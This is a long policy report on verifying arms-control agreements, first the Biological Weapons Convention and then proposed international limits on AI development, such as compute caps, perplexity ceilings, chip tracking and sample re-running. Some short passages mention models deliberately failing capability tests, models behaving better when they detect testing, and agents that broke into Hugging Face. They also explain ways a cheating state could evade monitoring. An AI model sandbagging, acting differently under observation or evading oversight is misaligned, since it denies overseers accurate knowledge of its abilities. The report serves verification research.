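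The equipment also has ordinary uses. James Lewis notes that early proposals for controls even considered restricting breweries, because brewers use similar equipment. Fluegel writes that this overlap has led some experts to believe true verification may be impossible.

A laboratory that violates the ban can also clean up quickly. Drug companies design their fermenters so that staff can sterilise them with steam between batches, which takes hours and removes most of the evidence. Inspectors would therefore expect to find a spotless fermenter at both a good vaccine plant and a weapons plant whose staff knew they were coming.

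In 1999 the Pentagon ran a project called Bacchus to test how much an outsider could notice when someone built a germ plant. A small team bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a working plant in the Nevada desert for about $1.6 million. The team made only harmless bacteria, and its purchases attracted little attention.

Bacchus also illustrates the problem of judging intent. Around the same time, the CIA built copies of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it worked. American lawyers considered both projects defensive and may well have been right, but American officials would have been furious to find a Russian laboratory doing the same. Governments keep such work secret partly because it reveals which attacks they could not stop.

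Commercial secrets can be unusually easy to steal in biology. A drug maker's most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria, which an inspector could carry away on a swab.

An outsider might also want to look inside a factory before judging it, because mistakes made from a distance can do serious harm. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, after a soil sample taken nearby seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence was weak, and many American officials later doubted it. James Lewis cites the strike as an example of a mistake about biological weapons, but the United States suspected chemical ones.

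These obstacles all matter less when a programme is large. An army that plans to use germs in war needs munitions, a test site, and vaccines for its own troops. For years, American intelligence watched the Soviet test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing preparations for war, but they would probably miss a few vials. Whether inspections are good enough depends on how much harm a government thinks a few vials could do.

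### What inspectors have found

Inspectors have examined real weapons programmes twice, in Russia and in Iraq.

In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts denied any weapons work and hid what they could. But at Vector, an institute in Siberia, a scientist told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox. The scientist's superiors had denied this, and by international agreement only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to hold the virus. The visitors also saw equipment that made little sense for making vaccines. The visit gave the two governments a much stronger case that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban.

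That December a Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites. Alibek recalled finding weapons buildings that nobody had used for years, and he concluded that the American programme had ended. His superiors wanted a report that said the opposite, which shows that an inspection can convince an inspector without convincing the government that sent him.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military sites. Russian inspectors asked to see Pfizer plants, and the experience left the American drug industry more hostile to inspections. The three governments were supposed to agree next on visits to military laboratories, but Russia never opened its own, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Outsiders have still not inspected the military laboratory in Yekaterinburg.

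Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the United Nations that it had never had one. Inspectors visited its main germ factory, Al Hakam, that year, and Iraqi officials said that it made animal feed. The inspectors could not disprove this just by looking at the factory.

The inspectors made progress by asking Iraq's foreign suppliers for sales records. These showed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On July 1, 1995, it admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. The inspectors had largely made their case before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, but only after his defection did Iraq admit to having loaded the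 agents into bombs and missile warheads.

Few governments would accept inspections like these. Iraq had just lost a war, was under severe sanctions, and had to let inspectors go almost anywhere, yet it still took them four years. They never managed to show that nothing was left. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks, relying heavily on a defector who had invented them. UN inspectors in Iraq at the time had found none, and neither did the Americans after they invaded.

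Britain and several other countries have also rehearsed inspections at their own laboratories and factories. The British government concluded from its trials in the early 1990s that inspectors could usually judge whether a site's work matched its stated purpose without learning commercial secrets. The inspectors compared what staff told them with the building's layout, records and supplies. But the hosts cooperated and had no weapons work to hide, so the trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching cheats.

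### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the BWC's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would add inspections to the convention. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

Under this draft, each member would have declared its most relevant sites every year, including biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens. To check these declarations, a new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly selected declared sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much they saw. If a declaration seemed wrong, other members could also have asked for an explanation and eventually for a visit. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a site or an outbreak, subject to a vote in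 the organisation's governing council.

Supporters of the draft expected the declarations to give each government a baseline. A state with a secret weapons programme would have had to leave the site out or lie about it. If a defector or a satellite later exposed the site, the false declaration would itself have been a violation, and other members would not have needed to prove what the state intended. Random visits would almost never have found a weapons programme in operation, and supporters did not expect them to. If such rules had applied in 1979, they would also have given the United States a formal way to request an investigation in Sverdlovsk.

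On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States rejected the draft and that no changes could save it. He argued that the measures would not catch or deter a determined cheat, who could work at an undeclared site, and that visits would endanger American biodefence and commercial secrets. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken the controls it and its allies use to keep sensitive equipment from suspect countries. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* notes that the decision upended seven years of negotiations, counting from the 1994 meeting that authorised them.

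The United States objected that the visits were both too weak to find anything and too intrusive to accept. Both objections can hold if the transparency–security trade-off is severe enough, although critics of the American decision doubted this. In the earlier numerical example, when the gain from cheating was 15 points, every level of access was either too low to deter cheating or too high to be safe. American officials believed that this was true of biology. The United States also had the largest biotechnology industry and the largest biodefence programme, so visits could reveal more there than in any other country.

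The weakest part of the American case is that the United States compared the protocol with reliable verification, when the actual alternative was no declarations or visits at all. Two months after it rejected the protocol, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. At a conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022.

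### What each government says about the others

Without inspections, governments have continued to accuse each other, and no neutral body has the job of settling the matter.

The US State Department's April 2025 compliance report covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both deny. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also says that China's military continued research in 2024 that could have military uses, partly with the help of AI. It repeats an American complaint that China has never disclosed details of an earlier programme, which the US believes included anthrax and plague. China says it has never had biological weapons.

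China and Russia make similar claims about the United States. According to the SIPRI yearbook, growing tension between the three powers led to accusations of violations in 2021. Chinese officials have repeatedly asked the United States to open Fort Detrick, the centre of its former biological weapons programme, to international inspectors. In March 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries.

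After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia said that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine replied that the money was for public health and for securing dangerous microbes left over from the Soviet period. Russia called a special meeting of BWC members, which reached no conclusion, and then became the first country to use the convention's complaint procedure. The Security Council voted against an investigation that November. Russia has never produced evidence that persuaded most other members.

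In June 2026 it received unexpected support from Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence. She announced what ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) calls new evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The Kyiv Post (2026) pointed out that her statement did not allege weapons work. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found that the declassified documents did not contain the figure of 120. According to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026), two of the slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

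A week later Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC, the state news site Vesti reported. Ukraine denied the accusation. An international inspectorate could have given undecided governments an independent account of what the laboratories do, though it might not have changed Rtishchev's mind.

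### The promise of an AI verification system

On September 23, 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead enforcement of the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was widely unexpected after a quarter-century of American resistance to verification. Responsible Statecraft reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested including it in an international agreement.

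Very little followed. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and The Trench found that the White House and the State Department published no plan to go with it. Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, expected the United States to submit a paper when members met in Geneva that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event on December 15, where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said AI might help by filling in the annual forms, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains, detecting outbreaks and improving the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When someone asked how an AI system could be made reliable enough for the job, the speakers avoided the question.

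Fluegel thought diplomats were wrong to concentrate on the technical flaws. He wanted them to treat the speech as a rare sign of presidential interest and offer Trump something he might like, such as a chance to export American AI tools to poorer members. This was sensible advice in early December 2025, but it depended on the administration staying interested. The American positions that CBW Events recorded in 2026 concerned the wording of the negotiating text.

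Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help the convention's members collect, compare and interpret information but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, adds that a cheat could use the same algorithms against the monitoring system.

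### Tools that would need less access

The most practical use of AI is probably the one Fluegel suggests, scanning public information for hints of covert programmes. A weapons programme has to hire people and buy supplies, and its scientists may suddenly stop publishing. Iraq's growth medium was such a clue, and a computer that compared trade records with hospital needs might have found it in much less than four years.

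Real weapons programmes are so rare that even an accurate AI system would mostly flag innocent laboratories. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which are secretly making weapons, and an AI system correctly flags 90 percent of the guilty ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is set generously high. The system would flag about 104 laboratories, of which only four or five would be guilty. A government could use that list to decide where to look next, but the list would be a terrible basis for a public accusation, and somebody would still have to visit the laboratories.

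Satellite images have a similar limit. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that images showed major new construction at Sergiev Posad, a Russian military site that once worked on smallpox weapons. Some of the buildings looked like high-security laboratories. Russia would need such laboratories to develop either vaccines or weapons, so the images could not show which it intended to develop.

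Genetic sequencing, which reads the order of the letters in an organism's DNA, can help investigators trace an outbreak. They can compare a patient's sample with known strains and look for signs of engineering. But in 2016 scientists published the genome of the Sverdlovsk anthrax, recovered from the tissue the pathologists had hidden, and found an ordinary strain with no sign of engineering. A genome can show where a microbe probably came from without showing why somebody was growing it. An instrument that searched only for agreed sequences and reported only whether it found them would at least keep a company's own strains secret.

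States can also invite visitors without waiting for a treaty. In 2018 Georgia opened the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work, to experts from more than a dozen countries. They reported nothing suspicious. Russia declined the invitation and repeated its accusations afterwards. Such visits are inexpensive and can reassure undecided governments. However, a government with something to hide will not invite visitors, or will choose carefully which building to show them.

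### The Working Group's last session

The main attempt to repair the convention is now a Working Group its members set up in 2022. Its mandate covers seven subjects and calls for developing measures "including possible legally binding measures" (Arms Control Today, 2024). It must report to a conference of all members in 2027. Every decision requires consensus, so any of the 189 members can block the report.

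The group was due to finish in December 2025 but did not. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted only a day because Russia blocked the agenda. The group then added sessions in February, August and December 2026.

By the end of the August session, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events. That figure overstates how close the group is to success. On the session's first morning, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted informally. Even the confirmed text is provisional, because members may withdraw their agreement if the whole report fails. The remaining 6.5 percent includes disputes that have lasted decades.

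One disagreement is about verification itself. Members agree that the 2027 conference should create a new group to discuss it, but not on what that group may consider. Some say no effective system can be voluntary, while others say a legally binding core would still need voluntary measures to supplement it. In February the United States proposed that the new group look only at the ban itself and the duty to destroy weapons. Many delegations objected, some of them because they want to verify every part of the treaty, including the promise to share peaceful biotechnology. In August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". On the last day of the August session, a Dutch mediator won agreement on almost all of the remaining points about what the discussions should cover.

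The dispute over sanctions and export controls has been harder to settle. Iran and some developing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse sales that could help someone make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as deeply contested, but reports good progress on a new body of scientific advisers. Linking trade to verification gives each side something to bargain with, but it also means that a dispute over sales of equipment such as fermenters can delay talks on inspecting it.

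Smaller disputes also take up time. The United States wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, and China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept. The United States also objected to letting non-members of the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries. Russia and Iran had raised the main objections in earlier sessions. In August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to read a proposal, and the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, said it was funny that the two could agree.

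James Lewis thinks that every additional participant makes an agreement harder to reach and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin. The Working Group's record supports his first point. But pathogens can come from any country, and a deal between three powers would not cover most of the world's laboratories.

The last session runs for five days from December 7, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie expects many governments would then be unwilling to work on it for another four years. Some delegates have already privately wondered about moving the work to the Geneva Protocol, which contains no promises about trade.

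If the session succeeds, the members will gain scientific advisers, a system for organising technical help, and a new group to discuss verification. Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to start some of this work immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032. Any inspections would need a further agreement, which the new group would have to negotiate.

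## How limits on AI could be checked

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) at least agree on what they have banned. Governments that want to limit AI must first choose what to measure, and they could draw the wrong conclusions from any of the obvious measures.

### Choosing what to limit

The most common proposal is to limit the compute used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Large training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so inspectors have something physical to look for. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and a limit of 10²⁴ would allow the model it was meant to prevent. Developers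 can also improve a model after its basic training, or run it for longer on each answer.

A limit on what models can do in tests is closer to what worries governments. An agreement might forbid models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. But it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that has the ability may still fail if the testers prompt it badly or give it the wrong tools. A developer would also want its model to score low, and could train it to fail.

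In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. They think AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. They are right about capabilities, but inspectors can still count chips and measure electricity use.

A rule about public release is the easiest to monitor, since anyone can see when a company releases a new model. Governments might require developers to test whether a model would help people get weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely. This rule would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models.

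### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. If a model always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

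*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on ceilings, set partly by perplexity, and stay below them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also wanted developers to check one another's safety claims, but did not say where the first limit should be.

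OpenAI published its own scores with the essay. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. (These are logarithms, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.) Pachocki accepted that the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stands. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards required before each step up.

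Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

His first objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

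Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

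OpenAI's data support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into fragments and which data it uses, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue with a mathematical proof in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be a poor way to choose the better of two models.

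The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the proposal despite these problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show that a developer could easily manipulate the score with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They expect competent auditors to catch anything so obvious, and think companies could improve a flawed standard over time. They are more worried that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or if someone stole the methods and passed them on.

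This defence works better for American companies than for rival states. The auditors would have to read a developer's training code and data, which are among the things Washington and Beijing would be least willing to show each other.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The more than 1,300 signatories were concerned about AI systems taking over the research that produces their successors. They left open whether and when anyone should use the tools to slow this process.

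The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the reasoning behind the letter and found reasonable evidence that automation is advancing quickly. The length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and the research group METR has forecast that AI will be able to do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, independent tests by Epoch AI, another research group, showed no recent acceleration in overall AI capabilities. IFP considered the dangers plausible but hard to measure.

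It also called the word "pacing" vague and proposed a narrower meaning, in which governments and companies would agree in advance on thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to deploying existing AI. Progress under this version could still be much faster than it is today.

Automated research would be difficult to inspect. A company might have AI write nearly all of its code while people still choose the experiments, and those choices may determine how fast the company advances. A chip running an AI researcher also looks much like a chip running a customer chatbot, since both run a trained model. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know what the model was working on, which is one of a company's most valuable secrets.

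### Finding the chips

The first step in checking any limit on AI is usually to find the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. A training run can be split across several sites, so no single building has to look suspicious. The chip supply chain is easier to watch because few companies can make advanced AI chips.

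The simplest method requires no new technology. Each government declares its chips, and inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start almost immediately if governments allowed it.

Servers in known places could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place.

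Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips. They can follow shipments, intercept communications, recruit informants, and use satellites to look for cooling equipment and waste heat. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town. Satellites would not detect a cluster of sixteen, which uses about 20 kilowatts.

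Small errors in the count could matter a great deal. Suppose a country has a million chips of this kind and inspectors account for 99 percent of them. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so the missing 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and one of 10²⁶ in a little over nine months. Records in China are already incomplete because of smuggling, and as Huawei's production grows, fewer of China's chips come through suppliers the United States can watch.

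### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors had found a data centre, its owner would have to keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium in a similar way, measuring kilograms of material rather than hours of computing.

To check the register, inspectors could attach a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips. A separate secure computer would compare this traffic with the declared work without showing the traffic to the inspectors. Power meters are less intrusive but provide less information. Inspectors could use them to detect when a chip declared idle is using as much electricity as a busy one.

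Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips instead of monitoring them. During training, chips must continually exchange the corrections they have calculated for the model's parameters. A full set of corrections can be as large as the model itself, possibly terabytes, whereas an answer to a customer is usually a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give each group only a narrow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it requires only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.

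This technique would work less well against reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers and the chips exchange corrections less often. It would do almost nothing to stop automated research. A technique that suits one kind of limit may be useless for another, so negotiators can't put off choosing the measure.

Inspectors might also need proof that a chip's memory is empty, either to rule out an undeclared model or to confirm that secret work they have finished checking is gone. They could fill the memory with random data and ask for all of it back. A chip that returned the data correctly would have had no room for anything else. The test would not detect copies kept elsewhere.

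### Re-running a sample

The most direct check is to repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Before the inspectors choose what to repeat, the owner gives them a digital fingerprint of each part of the register, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The owner keeps the files. The inspectors then choose parts at random and re-run them on a small cluster of computers that both governments have checked and neither believes will leak.

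Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips. In 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, which the owner divides into 21,600 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each. At the speed assumed above, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. To hide it, the owner must disguise about 694 segments, or 3.2 percent of the total. If inspectors re-run *n* segments and always recognise a disguised one, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ.

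| Segments re-run in 90 days | Share of all the work | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.23% | 80% |
| 92 | 0.43% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.93% | Over 99% |

Re-running 92 segments takes 92,000 chip-hours, which fewer than 50 chips could supply if they worked continuously. Those chips would cost roughly $1.5 million at 2025 prices, though a real cluster might need more of them to hold a large model in memory. The owner would gain little by spreading the forbidden run over a year. Inspectors would still re-run the same share of the false segments, although they would probably take longer to find one.

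More efficient training is a bigger problem. If better methods made a run dangerous at a tenth of the size, and governments lowered the limit to match, the same 92 checks would have only a 26 percent chance of finding such a run. Inspectors would have to re-run about 930 segments to get back to a 95 percent chance.

Honestly reported work can also fail to match, because AI chips round their calculations slightly differently depending on what else they are doing, and small differences can grow. If one honestly reported segment in a thousand fails for this reason, checking 92 segments produces a false alarm about 9 percent of the time, or about once every three years if inspectors check every quarter. A mismatch should therefore lead to another check before any accusation.

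None of this detects work that the owner leaves out of the register. To detect that, inspectors need to measure the chips' total activity very precisely. If power meters can estimate that total only to within 5 percent, the error in this data centre is about 1.1 million chip-hours, enough to hide the whole forbidden run. In a data centre ten times as large, an error of half a percent would be enough to hide it.

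How high the limit is set matters more than any of these details. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 10,000 chips for more than nine months, and noticing it would require hardly any checking. High limits are much easier to verify than low ones, but they also permit more dangerous models.

### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

If an agreement depends on tests, a developer could submit one model for testing and use another. A fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal the switch, provided that inspectors can trust the machine that calculates it. Some Nvidia chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and can certify which program it ran. Running the tests there could keep the owner's weights secret from the testers and the testers' questions secret from the owner, which would matter if the questions concerned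 biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this method to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

Inspectors could also sample the answers a model gives in ordinary use and re-run the same requests on the tested copy. If the answers differ by more than rounding can explain, the developer is probably using a different model.

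A matching fingerprint proves only that the model file is the same as the one tested. Developers update models often, and every update changes the fingerprint and may require new tests. The same model can do much more when it has better tools or more time. If it detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it does in use.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines several methods because no single one covers everything. It concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for months. For these, governments would need to know that each model was made as its developer claims and has the properties it is supposed to have, that all computing time at known data centres is accounted for, and that no large group of chips is hidden.

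The paper describes six ways to verify compliance, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Each could in principle work without the others.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, in the greatest detail | Some features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing | Governments must trust whoever designed and made the chip |
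| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Could fit some existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The analysis is unproven, and the tap might leak |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Whether declared work is real and adds up to the total | Could fit existing chips, but needs trusted clusters | Measurement errors, and work designed to pass the check |
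| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Ready to start and fairly simple | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Used in earlier agreements and fairly simple | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already exists and needs little cooperation | Hard to show the evidence to other countries |

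Several moderately good layers of verification can be strong together. If three layers each have a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, and they fail independently, at least one will detect it 94 percent of the time. But layers may not fail independently. A government that can scare an employee out of whistleblowing can also tell him what to say in an interview. A flaw in the seals on the equipment could undermine both taps and power meters.

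Automation also weakens the layers of verification that depend on people. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 percent if 200 people know, but only 18 percent if 20 do. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will become a poorer safeguard as the danger grows.

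Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but this doesn't show that the answers work. They warned that until researchers make substantial progress, determined states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. They thought governments could often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access, but the transparency–security trade-off makes such access hard to accept.

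### The 2026 pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has begun to build some of this equipment, including a pilot system that re-runs AI work. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network taps, and a method called DiFR that checks a model's answers while allowing for small rounding differences. The company is also working on power analysis and erasing memory.

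The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification equipment, and publishes its results, including failures. This is a better test of a method than a demonstration by its inventor, because an agreement would face opponents who wanted to cheat.

Amodo's article gives no detection rates or costs for either project, so the pilots show that people can build such systems but not yet how well the systems would catch a state breaking an agreement. Even a successful test on a few racks would not show whether the same equipment could monitor a site with 100,000 chips without slowing it down.

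According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI, even by some optimistic counts. A server with the latest chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. That is a large sum for a university laboratory but very little for a government or a frontier AI company.

IFP wants the American government and industry to set up a consortium to pay for this work. One of its proposals is a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. It also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign data centres, partly because a crisis might force governments to make a deal before the equipment is ready. IFP thinks any reliable agreement made before then would require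 large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for strict limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the text of a treaty that could halt AI progress for decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

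The draft suggests three numbers, as examples:

- It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do some training that should be monitored, but could not realistically complete a forbidden run alone. Many such groups working together could complete one, so the treaty also depends on tracking where chips go.

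These limits are very low. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

The draft would also restrict research, since better methods could otherwise make the limits on compute meaningless. The BWC has no such restriction. Intelligence agencies would watch researchers, and inspectors would interview them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list in monitored training runs, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

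This is the least convincing part of the plan. Research can take place on a whiteboard, and a small experiment may look much like ordinary software work. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees for well over a decade.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. In November 2025, they believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but advances in AI would make it less effective. Very low limits leave inspectors little room for error, and in the earlier example, each tenfold gain in efficiency gave inspectors about ten times as much work.

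### Military sites and monitoring hardware

Armed forces will want to keep inspectors out of their data centres. If an agreement exempted these sites completely, a state could do its forbidden training there. The agreement could instead limit the number of chips at each exempt site and track every delivery. Whether this works depends on how large a training run the agreement allows. A military site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only a month for one of 10²⁴. Governments could therefore exempt some useful military computing under a limit of 10²⁶, but almost none under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Several exempt sites could also combine their work, so the agreement would need to cap their total number of chips too.

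Each government would also fear that monitoring equipment was spying on it. China has already raised this complaint about American chips. In May 2025 American legislators proposed requiring that advanced chips for export be able to report their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or a "kill switch". Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage Chinese companies from buying American chips, but its concern had some basis, because a chip that can prove its location to an inspector can also reveal it to an enemy.

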